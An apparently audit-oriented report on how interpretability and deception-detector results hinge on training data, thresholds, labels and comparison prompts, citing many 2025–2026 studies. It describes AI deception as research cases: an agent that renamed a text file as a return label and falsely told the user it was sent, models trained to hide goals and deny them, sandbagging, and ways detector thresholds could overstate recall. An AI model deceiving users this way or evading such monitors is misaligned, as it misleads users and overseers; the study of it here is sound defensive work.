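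In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds at the sparsest setting, 56% at the middle one and almost none at the least sparse. Six statistics from a single training run predicted fairly well which features would reappear in another run. These statistics offer some help to an auditor who has only one autoencoder from the developer.

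In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as matching if it pointed in nearly the same direction in both autoencoders. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching features rose from 2% to 17% and then 29% as the training data increased. For another type, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. All of the autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score is no evidence that someone else would find the same features.

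Two features can have different labels even when they are each other's best match. In one moderately similar pair, the small autoencoder's feature was labeled as being about medical topics, particularly cancer, while the large autoencoder's was labeled as being about mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared choosing the training activations at random with choosing activations that were as different from each other as possible. Random choice gave better reconstruction, but varied choice gave features whose labels scored better in 79% of the comparisons. A developer could reasonably pick the second method for its better labels and end up with an autoencoder that represents the model's ordinary activity less well. At the smallest budget, the varied activations were 29% larger on average than those in the full stream.

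When a finding rests on a particular feature, the developer should be able to say what text the autoencoder was trained on, how the activations were chosen, and whether the feature reappeared in another training run. The auditor can test whether it reappears by having a second autoencoder trained with a new seed on text the auditor picks. If a similar feature appears, the next step is to suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way. If the second autoencoder is trained on too few tokens, such as 5 million, most features will fail to match, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the developer's finding was an accident.

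### Tools that put activations into words

An auditor who uses the developer's activation oracle or natural language autoencoder also gets whatever habits the tool picked up in training.

An activation oracle learns from questions paired with correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks in which the oracle predicts the words before or after an activation. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced only the conversational questions. The oracle's score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.310. They think many of the old questions were about details that the activations didn't contain, which would have taught the oracle to guess or to stay vague.

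Other biases could also produce a false all-clear. Bauer and colleagues noticed that oracles built on the Qwen models often answer "no" whatever the question. When one of these oracles had to detect sycophancy from a model's reasoning, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it leaned further towards "yes" in the sycophantic cases. When the researchers compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes" on a sycophantic case and a non-sycophantic one, it ranked the two correctly 83% of the time. An auditor who read only the answers would have concluded that there was little sycophancy to find, or that the oracle couldn't detect it.

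Natural language autoencoders don't need questions and answers, but the half that writes descriptions produces nonsense unless it is first trained on examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write these examples by summarizing text snippets, with a prompt that asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point. They acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces "unknown biases", which they did not study carefully. The summaries came in short paragraphs with topic headings, and the finished tool still writes this way. About 95% of the text used in training resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came from training transcripts of earlier Claude models. An auditor who uses the tool on Claude is therefore relying on descriptions whose style and content may reflect examples written by the developer's own model.

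The developer also decides which layer the tool reads and when its training stops. For the Haiku model with the hidden motive, the output of a tool trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study. The output of tools trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The researchers knew which layer to try because earlier work had located the relevant feature. Anthropic trained the tools in its main evaluations on the later layer, and an auditor who had only a tool for that layer could have missed the explanation.

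The length of training affects what the descriptions reveal. Bazzani and Mossing found that early in training, descriptions became much better at revealing a book's historical period, but they then got worse at it while the reconstruction score kept improving. Training that rewards accurate reconstruction can make descriptions lose information that an auditor wants but that doesn't help reconstruct the activation.

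#### Whether the descriptions are true

A description may identify the right activation and still contain false statements about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for these two properties separately by having a scoring model compare a true description of an activation with rival descriptions, over 40 conversations. The scoring model picked the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It did so in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent descriptions of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims, where guessing would have been right half the time.

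Studies disagree somewhat about how training affects the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat in Claude models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard method added more unsupported details as training went on, while also making descriptions more useful for predicting what the model would do. They curbed this increase with a different training signal in three families of open models. An auditor can't assume that a developer's tool behaves like either group's, so the auditor needs an error rate measured on that tool.

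Repeating the measurement removes some of the errors. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept only the cases in which at least eight answers agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left only 19% of the cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. These checks help against random inventions, but if training taught the tool to report graders and tests everywhere, it will do so every time.

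The prompts given to the audited model also affect what the tool reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone in a lab. The tool's measure of whether the model suspected a test fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. This is reassuring about the tool, since more realistic prompts should arouse less suspicion, but it also means that a developer could lower its reported figure by rewriting the prompts, without changing the model.

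An auditor who receives descriptions from such a tool should ask who wrote its first training examples, what text it was trained on, and whether the developer chose the layer and the stopping point before or after seeing the results. The most convincing replication would apply a second tool to the same activations, after training it on different text with starting summaries from another company's model. This is practical for open models. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model in 10 hours on one high-end GPU, and one for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 hours on a somewhat better GPU. Anthropic's main training stage for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

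Training a natural language autoencoder starts from copies of the model, so if the model is closed, the developer would have to run the training on the auditor's data. An easier test is to write texts that give the model no reason to have the suspected thought, then count how often the developer's tool reports it anyway. If the tool reports that the model suspects a test on 5% of ordinary recipes, a rate of 6% on other texts is little evidence of real suspicion.

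### Findings that hold across datasets

A developer can fairly reply that many findings, such as those about refusal, still hold when the data changes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for several kinds of refusal and non-compliance and finds that they differ geometrically, as the concept directions from ADE20k and Pascal did. But pushing a model's activations along any of them has a similar effect on prompts from different datasets, making the model refuse more, even when the request is harmless. Low similarity between two directions therefore doesn't show that one of them is wrong. The similar effects also mean that a company that found a direction by using weapons requests couldn't claim on that basis that the direction is specific to weapons.

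Autoencoder features also look more reliable when researchers consider what they do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small older model, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features were stable and came back in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group came back in almost none. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, they also covered much the same region of the activations in each run, so they seem to reflect a real region that each autoencoder divides differently.

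This supports trusting a feature that has a large effect on the model's output, but the researchers measured the average effect on general text. A feature that matters only when a model hides something would have a very small average effect on such text, even though it may be the one the auditor cares about.

Tools that describe activations can work well beyond their training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from original models, then used them on versions fine-tuned to keep a secret or give bad advice. The oracles matched or beat the best other method on three of four tasks. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, they did best with the most varied training data. Absolute accuracy was sometimes low, such as 21% on one secret-word task, where the best earlier tool that used the model's internals scored 4%. In the exercise with the hidden motive,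 agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause even though the tool's training text contained none of the invented documents. The tool had started as a copy of the model under audit, which had been trained on them.

The best evidence for a finding often comes from outside the tool. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Anthropic's researchers suspected a fault in the training data, searched the data, and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. An outside auditor with the same descriptions would have had to get access to the training data or ask Anthropic to search it.

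## How a deception detector's score depends on its examples and threshold

A developer can sum up a deception detector in one line, such as "catches 95% of lies with 1% false positives". Both percentages, and the detector itself, depend on examples that someone chose, even though this summary looks easier to check than a label on a neuron.

### Building a linear detector

The blue-whale detector is linear, meaning its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Building and testing a linear detector takes five steps.

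| Step | What the builder does | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collects honest and deceptive replies | The replies, and the label on each one |
| 2 | Runs them through the model and averages the activations over each reply, which gives one list of numbers, h, per reply | The layer, often by comparing results on a further set of examples |
| 3 | Fits a direction, w, that separates the two groups | The fitting method (the data comes from step 1) |
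| 4 | Scores a set of honest replies, the controls, and sets a threshold, t, that 1% of them exceed | The controls, which can differ from the honest replies in step 1 |
| 5 | Scores a set of test lies and reports recall, the share that exceeds the threshold | The test lies |

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give formulas for two common ways of fitting the direction. The simpler one subtracts the average activation of the honest replies from that of the deceptive ones:

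w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest), with the score s(h) = w·h

Logistic regression instead looks for the weights w and constant b that best predict the labels:

P(deceptive | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In both cases, the last two steps are simple counting:

share of controls with s(h) > t = 1%

recall = (number of test lies with s(h) > t) / (number of test lies)

Researchers often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it still depends on which lies and honest replies are in the test.

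### Four reports from one detector

Suppose the scores for each kind of reply are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and differ only in their average. Ordinary honest replies, such as answers to factual questions, average 0. Honest replies that resemble deception, such as fiction, average 1. Lies the model tells on instruction average 4, and lies it tells unprompted average 2.

In a normal distribution, 1% of values are more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The threshold is therefore 2.33 with the easy controls and 3.33 with the harder ones. The average score for instructed lies is 1.67 above the lower threshold, so 95% of them exceed it. The other three figures are calculated the same way.

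| Honest controls | Threshold | Recall on instructed lies | Recall on unprompted lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (average 0) | 2.33 | 95% | 37% |
| Harder, such as fiction (average 1) | 3.33 | 75% | 9% |

For the same model and detector, a developer could report a detection rate of 95% and a critic 9%, both "at 1% false positives". AUROC also varies, from 0.998 for instructed lies against easy controls to 0.76 for unprompted lies against harder controls.

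The controls should resemble the honest replies that the detector will be used on, so easy controls are sometimes acceptable. With the threshold at 2.33, the detector would flag about 9% of fiction, which matters a lot for a general chatbot but very little for a system that only answers questions about train times.

Real detectors can be just as sensitive to the threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and added pressures, such as a message from a manager or a broken file. They trained detectors to recognise false reports to the user. On runs by Google's Gemini models, one detector had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 19% of the runs with false reports when the threshold allowed 1% false positives, 57% at 2%, and 100% at 5%. Only 37 runs had false reports, so these percentages are rough.

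A detector's false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per run. Zhang and colleagues counted false positives per turn but recall per run, and runs averaged 16 turns across the models they tested. If false alarms on different turns were independent, the 1% threshold would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs, and the 5% threshold in about 56%. False alarms probably cluster in the same runs, which would lower these shares, but they would still be well above 1% and 5%.

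### Apollo Research's detector

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known detector of this kind in 2025, and Natarajan and colleagues used its method for their blue-whale detector. Apollo trained the detector on lies that a model was told to tell about simple facts. It then tested the detector in more elaborate scenarios, including one in which a model playing a stock trader hides its use of inside information from its boss. Apollo reported that the detector caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%.

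Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the detector at the UK AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the reported recall only by copying an apparent error in the published code. According to the written description, the method averages the token scores within each control reply and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of these averages exceed. The code instead pools the scores of all tokens and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of tokens exceed. When Cooney and colleagues followed the description, recall on a set of roleplayed lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

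The correction changed only the threshold. Recall fell, so the corrected threshold must be higher, and the original had presumably flagged more than 1% of honest replies. Nothing suggests that the error was deliberate, and outsiders could find it because Apollo had released its code. An auditor with only the headline figure could not have noticed it.

Cooney and colleagues also tested the detector on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. Some of these models, for example, invented academic citations when answering questions about AI safety and denied it when asked. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these trained-in lies, but AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. If the scores were normally distributed, as in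 the worked example, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. So the detector could still partly tell lies from honest replies, but its threshold, which came from answers to ordinary requests, was badly placed for these conversations.

### Kinds of deception that the training examples leave out

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, contains several kinds of lies by open models, each with its own rule for what counts as a lie. Moustafa and colleagues trained a logistic detector on other examples and tested it on four of these sets, using the model Mistral Small 3.1. These are the results for the deeper of the two layers they tried:

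| Set | What counts as a lie | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | On instruction, the model claims something about itself that contradicts what it otherwise says | 0.84 | 99% |
| Gender Secret | A model trained to know the user's gender denies knowing it | 0.56 | 10% |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | After the user mentions a harmful purpose, the model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 76% |
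| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous, although it does know | 0.13 | 0% |

A developer who tested only on the Convincing Game could report 99% recall. The 76% recall in the third row is also misleading, because with an AUROC of 0.31, the detector must also have flagged more than half of the honest replies. In the last row, honest replies usually scored higher than lies. Detectors trained on part of each set, with a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive, had AUROCs between 0.82 and 1, so the activations did contain the relevant information.

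Other researchers have found similar drops. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie, and training on more lies of the original kind sometimes made the score on new kinds slightly worse. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a detector on roleplayed lies and tested it on three other sets that Apollo had used. Its AUROC was 0.87 on one insider-trading set, 0.71 on another, and 0.61 on a set in which the model deliberately underperforms.

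Changing the topic seems to affect a detector's score much less than changing the kind of lie. In *Rift* (2026), a detector trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers when tested on science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and the detector may have learned to recognise it. A developer could describe such a result as success on unseen data, even though only the topics were new and the model was made to lie in the same way as in training.

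Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 detectors with different settings to measure which choices most affect performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts in the training statements. With Apollo's default wording, AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten test sets. An auditor who can replace only one part of the training data should therefore replace the instructions.

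Instructed lies can be a reasonable guide to unprompted ones. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. A detector trained on unprompted lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed lies. The best result on unprompted lies after training on instructed ones was 0.89, not far below the 0.93 of a detector trained on unprompted lies. The gap was much larger when the detector also had to tell fabrication from omission. After training on instructed lies, it correctly identified only 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of unprompted omissions.

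Broader training data can help a lot. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that detectors trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on other kinds. However, their AUROC was only about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A detector trained on all the kinds, including this one, did well on every set. The same model's activations supported a working detector, so the earlier failure came from the training examples.

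The best evidence that detectors can recognise unfamiliar lies comes from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. About half contain a falsehood, which generally contradicts a well-known fact or information earlier in the conversation. The researchers then tested the detectors on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The detectors' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models.

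These detectors were also more complex than linear ones, so the data may not explain the whole result. The test included only denials that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning had also judged to be lies, which probably removed harder cases. Asking the model whether it had lied, and comparing how likely it was to admit or deny it, worked about as well on the median model. Still, the result is much better than earlier ones on the same kind of model, so an auditor shouldn't assume that every detector fails outside its training data.

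Even with a good detector, the result can depend heavily on which conversations are supplied. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users it behaved normally. At a false positive rate of about 2%, the detector caught 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, so an auditor given only conversations with free users would have found almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in those conversations.

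### Who decides what counts as a lie

A detector learns whatever separates replies labelled deceptive from replies labelled honest, so whoever assigns the labels largely determines what it detects. This matters more because lies are hard to recognise. A false statement is a lie only if the model in some sense believes otherwise, and nobody can directly observe what the model believes.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be reacting to the name, as an opossum plays dead when threatened. Researchers have to check how the model behaves when circumstances change to tell whether its wrong answers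 are a reflex or part of a strategy.

Roleplay causes a second difficulty. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and must answer the president's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, and added descriptions of the agent's posture and expression. This would count as a lie under MASK's rules, but the model may have been treating the exchange as fiction.

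Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If Gemini had come to believe this, its claim was sincere. That possibility casts some doubt on labels in sets such as the Convincing Game, which rely on what a model says about itself in other contexts.

Labels can be wrong for more ordinary reasons too. Cooney and colleagues used a model that doesn't refuse harmful questions to check the Harm-Pressure Choice answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Its answers conflicted with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. They estimate that about a third of the underlying multiple-choice questions may have a faulty answer key, which can lead to a model's answer being labeled a "lie" when it switches to the right one. They found hardly any clear errors in another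 team's version of the dataset, made with a different model, so an auditor can't infer the quality of the labels from the benchmark's name.

#### Rules for labelling

Labels are easier to check when the labeling rule doesn't require judging intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues label a reply as a knowing falsehood if it includes a statement the model believes is false. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief: clear information earlier in the conversation, a different answer from the model once the pressure to lie is gone, or training in which the model could have done well only by learning the fact. They estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, but they measured this against the labels of another AI model applying a similar definition. The estimate therefore shows that they applied the definition consistently, but not whether the definition is right.

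Zhang and colleagues compare an agent's report with the log of what it did. In one task, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the file was unreadable. It wrote a text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it and told the user it had sent the printable label. Zhang and colleagues count explicit false claims as deception, and also evasive wording and omissions if the agent already knew the relevant fact. Under Hollinsworth and colleagues' rule, a misleading reply that contains only true statements isn't a falsehood. If two developers each used a different one of these definitions, their "deception" rates wouldn't be comparable.

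An AI model often assigns the labels. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also wrote some of their detectors' training examples and was one of the nine models they tested. Yoo and Skapars used GPT-4o and removed the replies it labeled ambiguous. Removing ambiguous replies is reasonable in research, but recall on the remaining clear cases will probably be higher than in practice.

The labelling method can also favour one detector over another. Cooney and colleagues wanted evidence that their trained models held the beliefs they denied. One model that had learned the user was a woman used feminine forms when she asked it to translate a sentence about herself into French. But for the main test, the researchers kept only transcripts in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. An AI judge that reads this reasoning did best of all the detectors, with a balanced accuracy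 of 0.82, which the researchers attribute partly to how they selected the transcripts.

Disputes over labels are hardest to settle once the scores are known. Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. They argue that the model probably didn't believe it had this goal, so its denials weren't really lies. Their evidence is that AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They may well be right, but a developer could make the same argument about any lie its detector missed.

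### What the auditor should hold

An auditor needs honest controls that the developer didn't choose, including some that are likely to cause false alarms, such as fiction, roleplay and honest answers given under pressure to lie. A detector built with Apollo's default wording flags a lot of harmless fiction. Natarajan and colleagues also found that it flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, whose instructions encouraged it to play down safety problems.

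The number of controls also matters. With 100 controls, a threshold set to flag 1% of them depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores. Even if the detector flags none of 300 new honest replies, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

The auditor should also have examples of at least one kind of deception that the developer didn't use to build or tune the detector. These should resemble the behaviour being audited. An audit of whether a model hides its abilities, for example, needs examples of that as well as false factual statements. The set doesn't have to be very large. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team had its own validation chats, including 16 with prompted deception, 17 with unprompted deception and 7 ambiguous ones that leaned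 towards deception. Sets this small can reveal a complete failure but can't measure recall precisely. If a detector caught 9 of 17 deceptive chats, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 74%.

The auditor should write the labelling rule before seeing any scores and have a person check a sample of the labels. Luikham labelled 120 replies by hand and agreed with the AI judge on 85% of them for fabrication and 82% for omission. At that level of agreement, a difference of a few percentage points between two detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

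The threshold rule also has to be fixed in advance. It should specify the controls, the permitted false positive rate, the layer, how to combine scores over tokens and turns, and whether the rate applies to turns, replies or whole conversations. Otherwise someone can try several versions and report the best, perhaps innocently. Natarajan and colleagues' results show how much choosing the best version afterward can change a score. Apollo's default wording had an average AUROC of 0.689 over the ten test sets. Choosing one alternative in advance, using separate validation data, raised this to 0.721. Picking the best wording for each test set after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. Some of that further gain may be real, since the best wording on one half of a test set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time. The auditor can't tell how much without new data.

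If the developer has to run the detector, the auditor should ask for the score of every reply instead of a count of flagged replies. The auditor can then set one threshold on easy controls and another on hard ones, and report recall separately for each kind of lie.

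## Choosing baselines and comparison prompts

Most interpretability findings are differences between one input and a reference set, between two prompts, or between two models. Someone has to choose the comparison, such as the honest controls used to set a detector's threshold. Whoever chooses it influences the result, even if the model and the tool stay the same.

### Reference data in feature attribution

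Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. It is most common for models that score people or cases using a table of facts, such as a lender's model of credit risk. One popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a payoff among players according to what each one adds. SHAP measures what an input adds by replacing it with values from a set of reference data and recording how the score changes.

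A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent, the attribution for each input is then simple:

attribution = weight × (value − reference mean)

The reference mean is the input's average in the reference data. The attributions add up to the difference between this person's score and the average score in the reference data.

Suppose one input is a sensitive attribute, such as membership of an ethnic group, with 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Its weight is 5, and a higher score means a higher risk. For a member of the group, the attribution depends on how many members the reference data contains:

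half are members: 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5

nine in ten are members: 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5

The model still adds 5 points to every member's score. If missed payments contribute 1.2 points in both cases, ethnicity is the larger factor with the first reference set and the smaller one with the second. With a reference set of only members, the attribution for ethnicity would be zero.

All of these figures are calculated correctly. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the reference data as part of the quantity that SHAP estimates, so SHAP estimates a different quantity for each reference set. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the value for a reference set is the average of the values for each reference case separately. In the example, comparing the applicant with a non-member gives 5 and comparing them with another member gives 0, so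 an even mix of the two gives 2.5.

A developer can arrive at a low attribution for a sensible reason, such as comparing an applicant with similar applicants because it seems fair. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that reference data clustered around the case being explained gave non-zero values only for certain functions, such as strongly nonlinear ones. According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice of reference data often matters little if the data resembles the model's training data, but the paper also cites work in which manipulated reference data badly distorted the attributions.

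The auditor needs the reference data, or at least the mean of each input and the reason for choosing that data. For a linear model, the weight on ethnicity is a better measure of whether ethnicity matters, since it doesn't depend on reference data. For other models, the auditor can calculate the attribution once against all applicants and once against only those outside the ethnic group.

### Comparison prompts in activation patching

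Activation patching detects only what differs between two prompts, so a developer can study different parts of a model with the same sentence by changing the prompt it is compared with. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation locates those that store the language.

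Two comparisons that seem to test the same thing can give different results. Zhang and Nanda altered the landmark by either swapping it for another landmark or adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. With noise, the components that recall facts in GPT-2 XL seemed to be concentrated around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped names. On another task, the two methods picked out different attention heads, which move information between tokens. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal working, so they recommend swaps, but they don't claim that the results with noise are false.

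Researchers often then assemble the important components into a circuit, the part of the model they think is responsible for a behaviour, and test it by disabling everything else. The best-studied circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John". In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit using other reasonable ways of disabling the rest of the model, some of which gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

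Miller and colleagues argue that how activations are overwritten partly defines the circuit's task. Overwriting them with zeros deletes the information that the next word should be a name, so a successful circuit has to compute that as well as the right name. Overwriting them with averages from similar sentences keeps this information, so the circuit only has to select the right name.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) isolates the effect of the comparison prompts. The researchers kept the prompts that showed a behaviour in Gemma 2 2B and changed only the prompts they compared them with. For each set of comparison prompts, they found a circuit and used it to push the model away from the behaviour. The table shows how much each circuit overlapped with the original (shared connections as a share of all connections in either circuit) and how far the behaviour fell.

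| Comparison prompts | Toxicity: shared connections | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: shared connections | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 100% | 0.167 | 100% | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 82% | 0.191 | 20% | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 36% | 0.170 | 0% | 0 |
| General web text | 7% | 0.118 | 0% | 0 |

Using web text as the comparison for toxicity led to an almost entirely different circuit, though it still reduced the behaviour. For sycophancy, the method failed with unrelated text because the sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions and the unrelated texts were not, so it couldn't separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format. A developer who had compared sycophantic answers with web text could have truthfully reported finding no circuit for sycophancy.

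Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five small language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different but worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) similarly found a shared core in a protein model after altering the input sequences in four ways. But in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits from one variant of a task often failed on another.

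An auditor who finds two circuits using two different comparisons should test each circuit on the other's prompts before concluding that they conflict. It also helps to run control patches that shouldn't work. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two: one patches the same attention heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different words, and the other patches randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The researchers accept the circuit only if the real patch outperforms both controls.

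### Control tasks

A detector can score well because the activations contain the relevant information, or because the detector itself has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to tell these apart. They trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of classifier on these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, a classifier can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

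linear classifier: 97.2% − 71.2% = 26.0 points

classifier with one hidden layer: 97.3% − 92.8% = 4.5 points

The second classifier is slightly more accurate, but it memorises so well that its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Someone who saw only the first column of numbers would probably have preferred it.

High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the result, but low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74% on a control task with random labels, which made it look like the least selective method, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They question the assumption that random labels can't be recovered from the activations themselves.

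Random labels have to match the shortcut the auditor is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains classifiers to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will work. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a classifier could do well by recognising the position. One control tests for this directly by giving every activation at a position the same random label. The other tests whether the classifier can tell which activations at the same position will work, by shuffling the real labels among them.

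To test a deception detector, the auditor could retrain it using one random label per scenario, shared by all of that scenario's conversations. If the retrained detector predicts these labels well on other conversations from the same scenarios, the original detector's score may partly come from recognising scenarios.

Auditors need honest examples to check whether a detector has learned some other feature that usually accompanies deception. The examples must share that feature, and a control task can't replace them. *Position* (2026) ran Apollo Research's detectors on sarcasm, on a game in which only wrong answers are allowed, and on a translator's faithful rendering of someone else's deceptive line. The detectors often produced many false positives.

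### Random models and random autoencoders

Researchers can also replace the model with an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with random weights. They had another model label the features, then scored the labels. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a separate control that kept the trained model but gave each word a new random representation each time it appeared.

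Comparing a model with a copy that has random weights tests whether a good score depends on anything the model learned. If the copy gets the same score, the score may reflect patterns in the text, but the trained model's features could still be meaningful. Features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. An auditor studying an abstract feature, such as concealment, should check that it responds to many different wordings.

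In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged but restricted the autoencoder, either fixing parts of it at random values or letting them move only slightly from a random start. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for matching single features to known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. A label score of 0.90 is therefore little evidence of what an autoencoder learned unless the developer also reports the score of a restricted version.

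### Reading the transcript instead

Access to activations is hard to negotiate, so an auditor should know whether activations reveal more than the text does. The usual test is to give the same task to a model that can read only the text.

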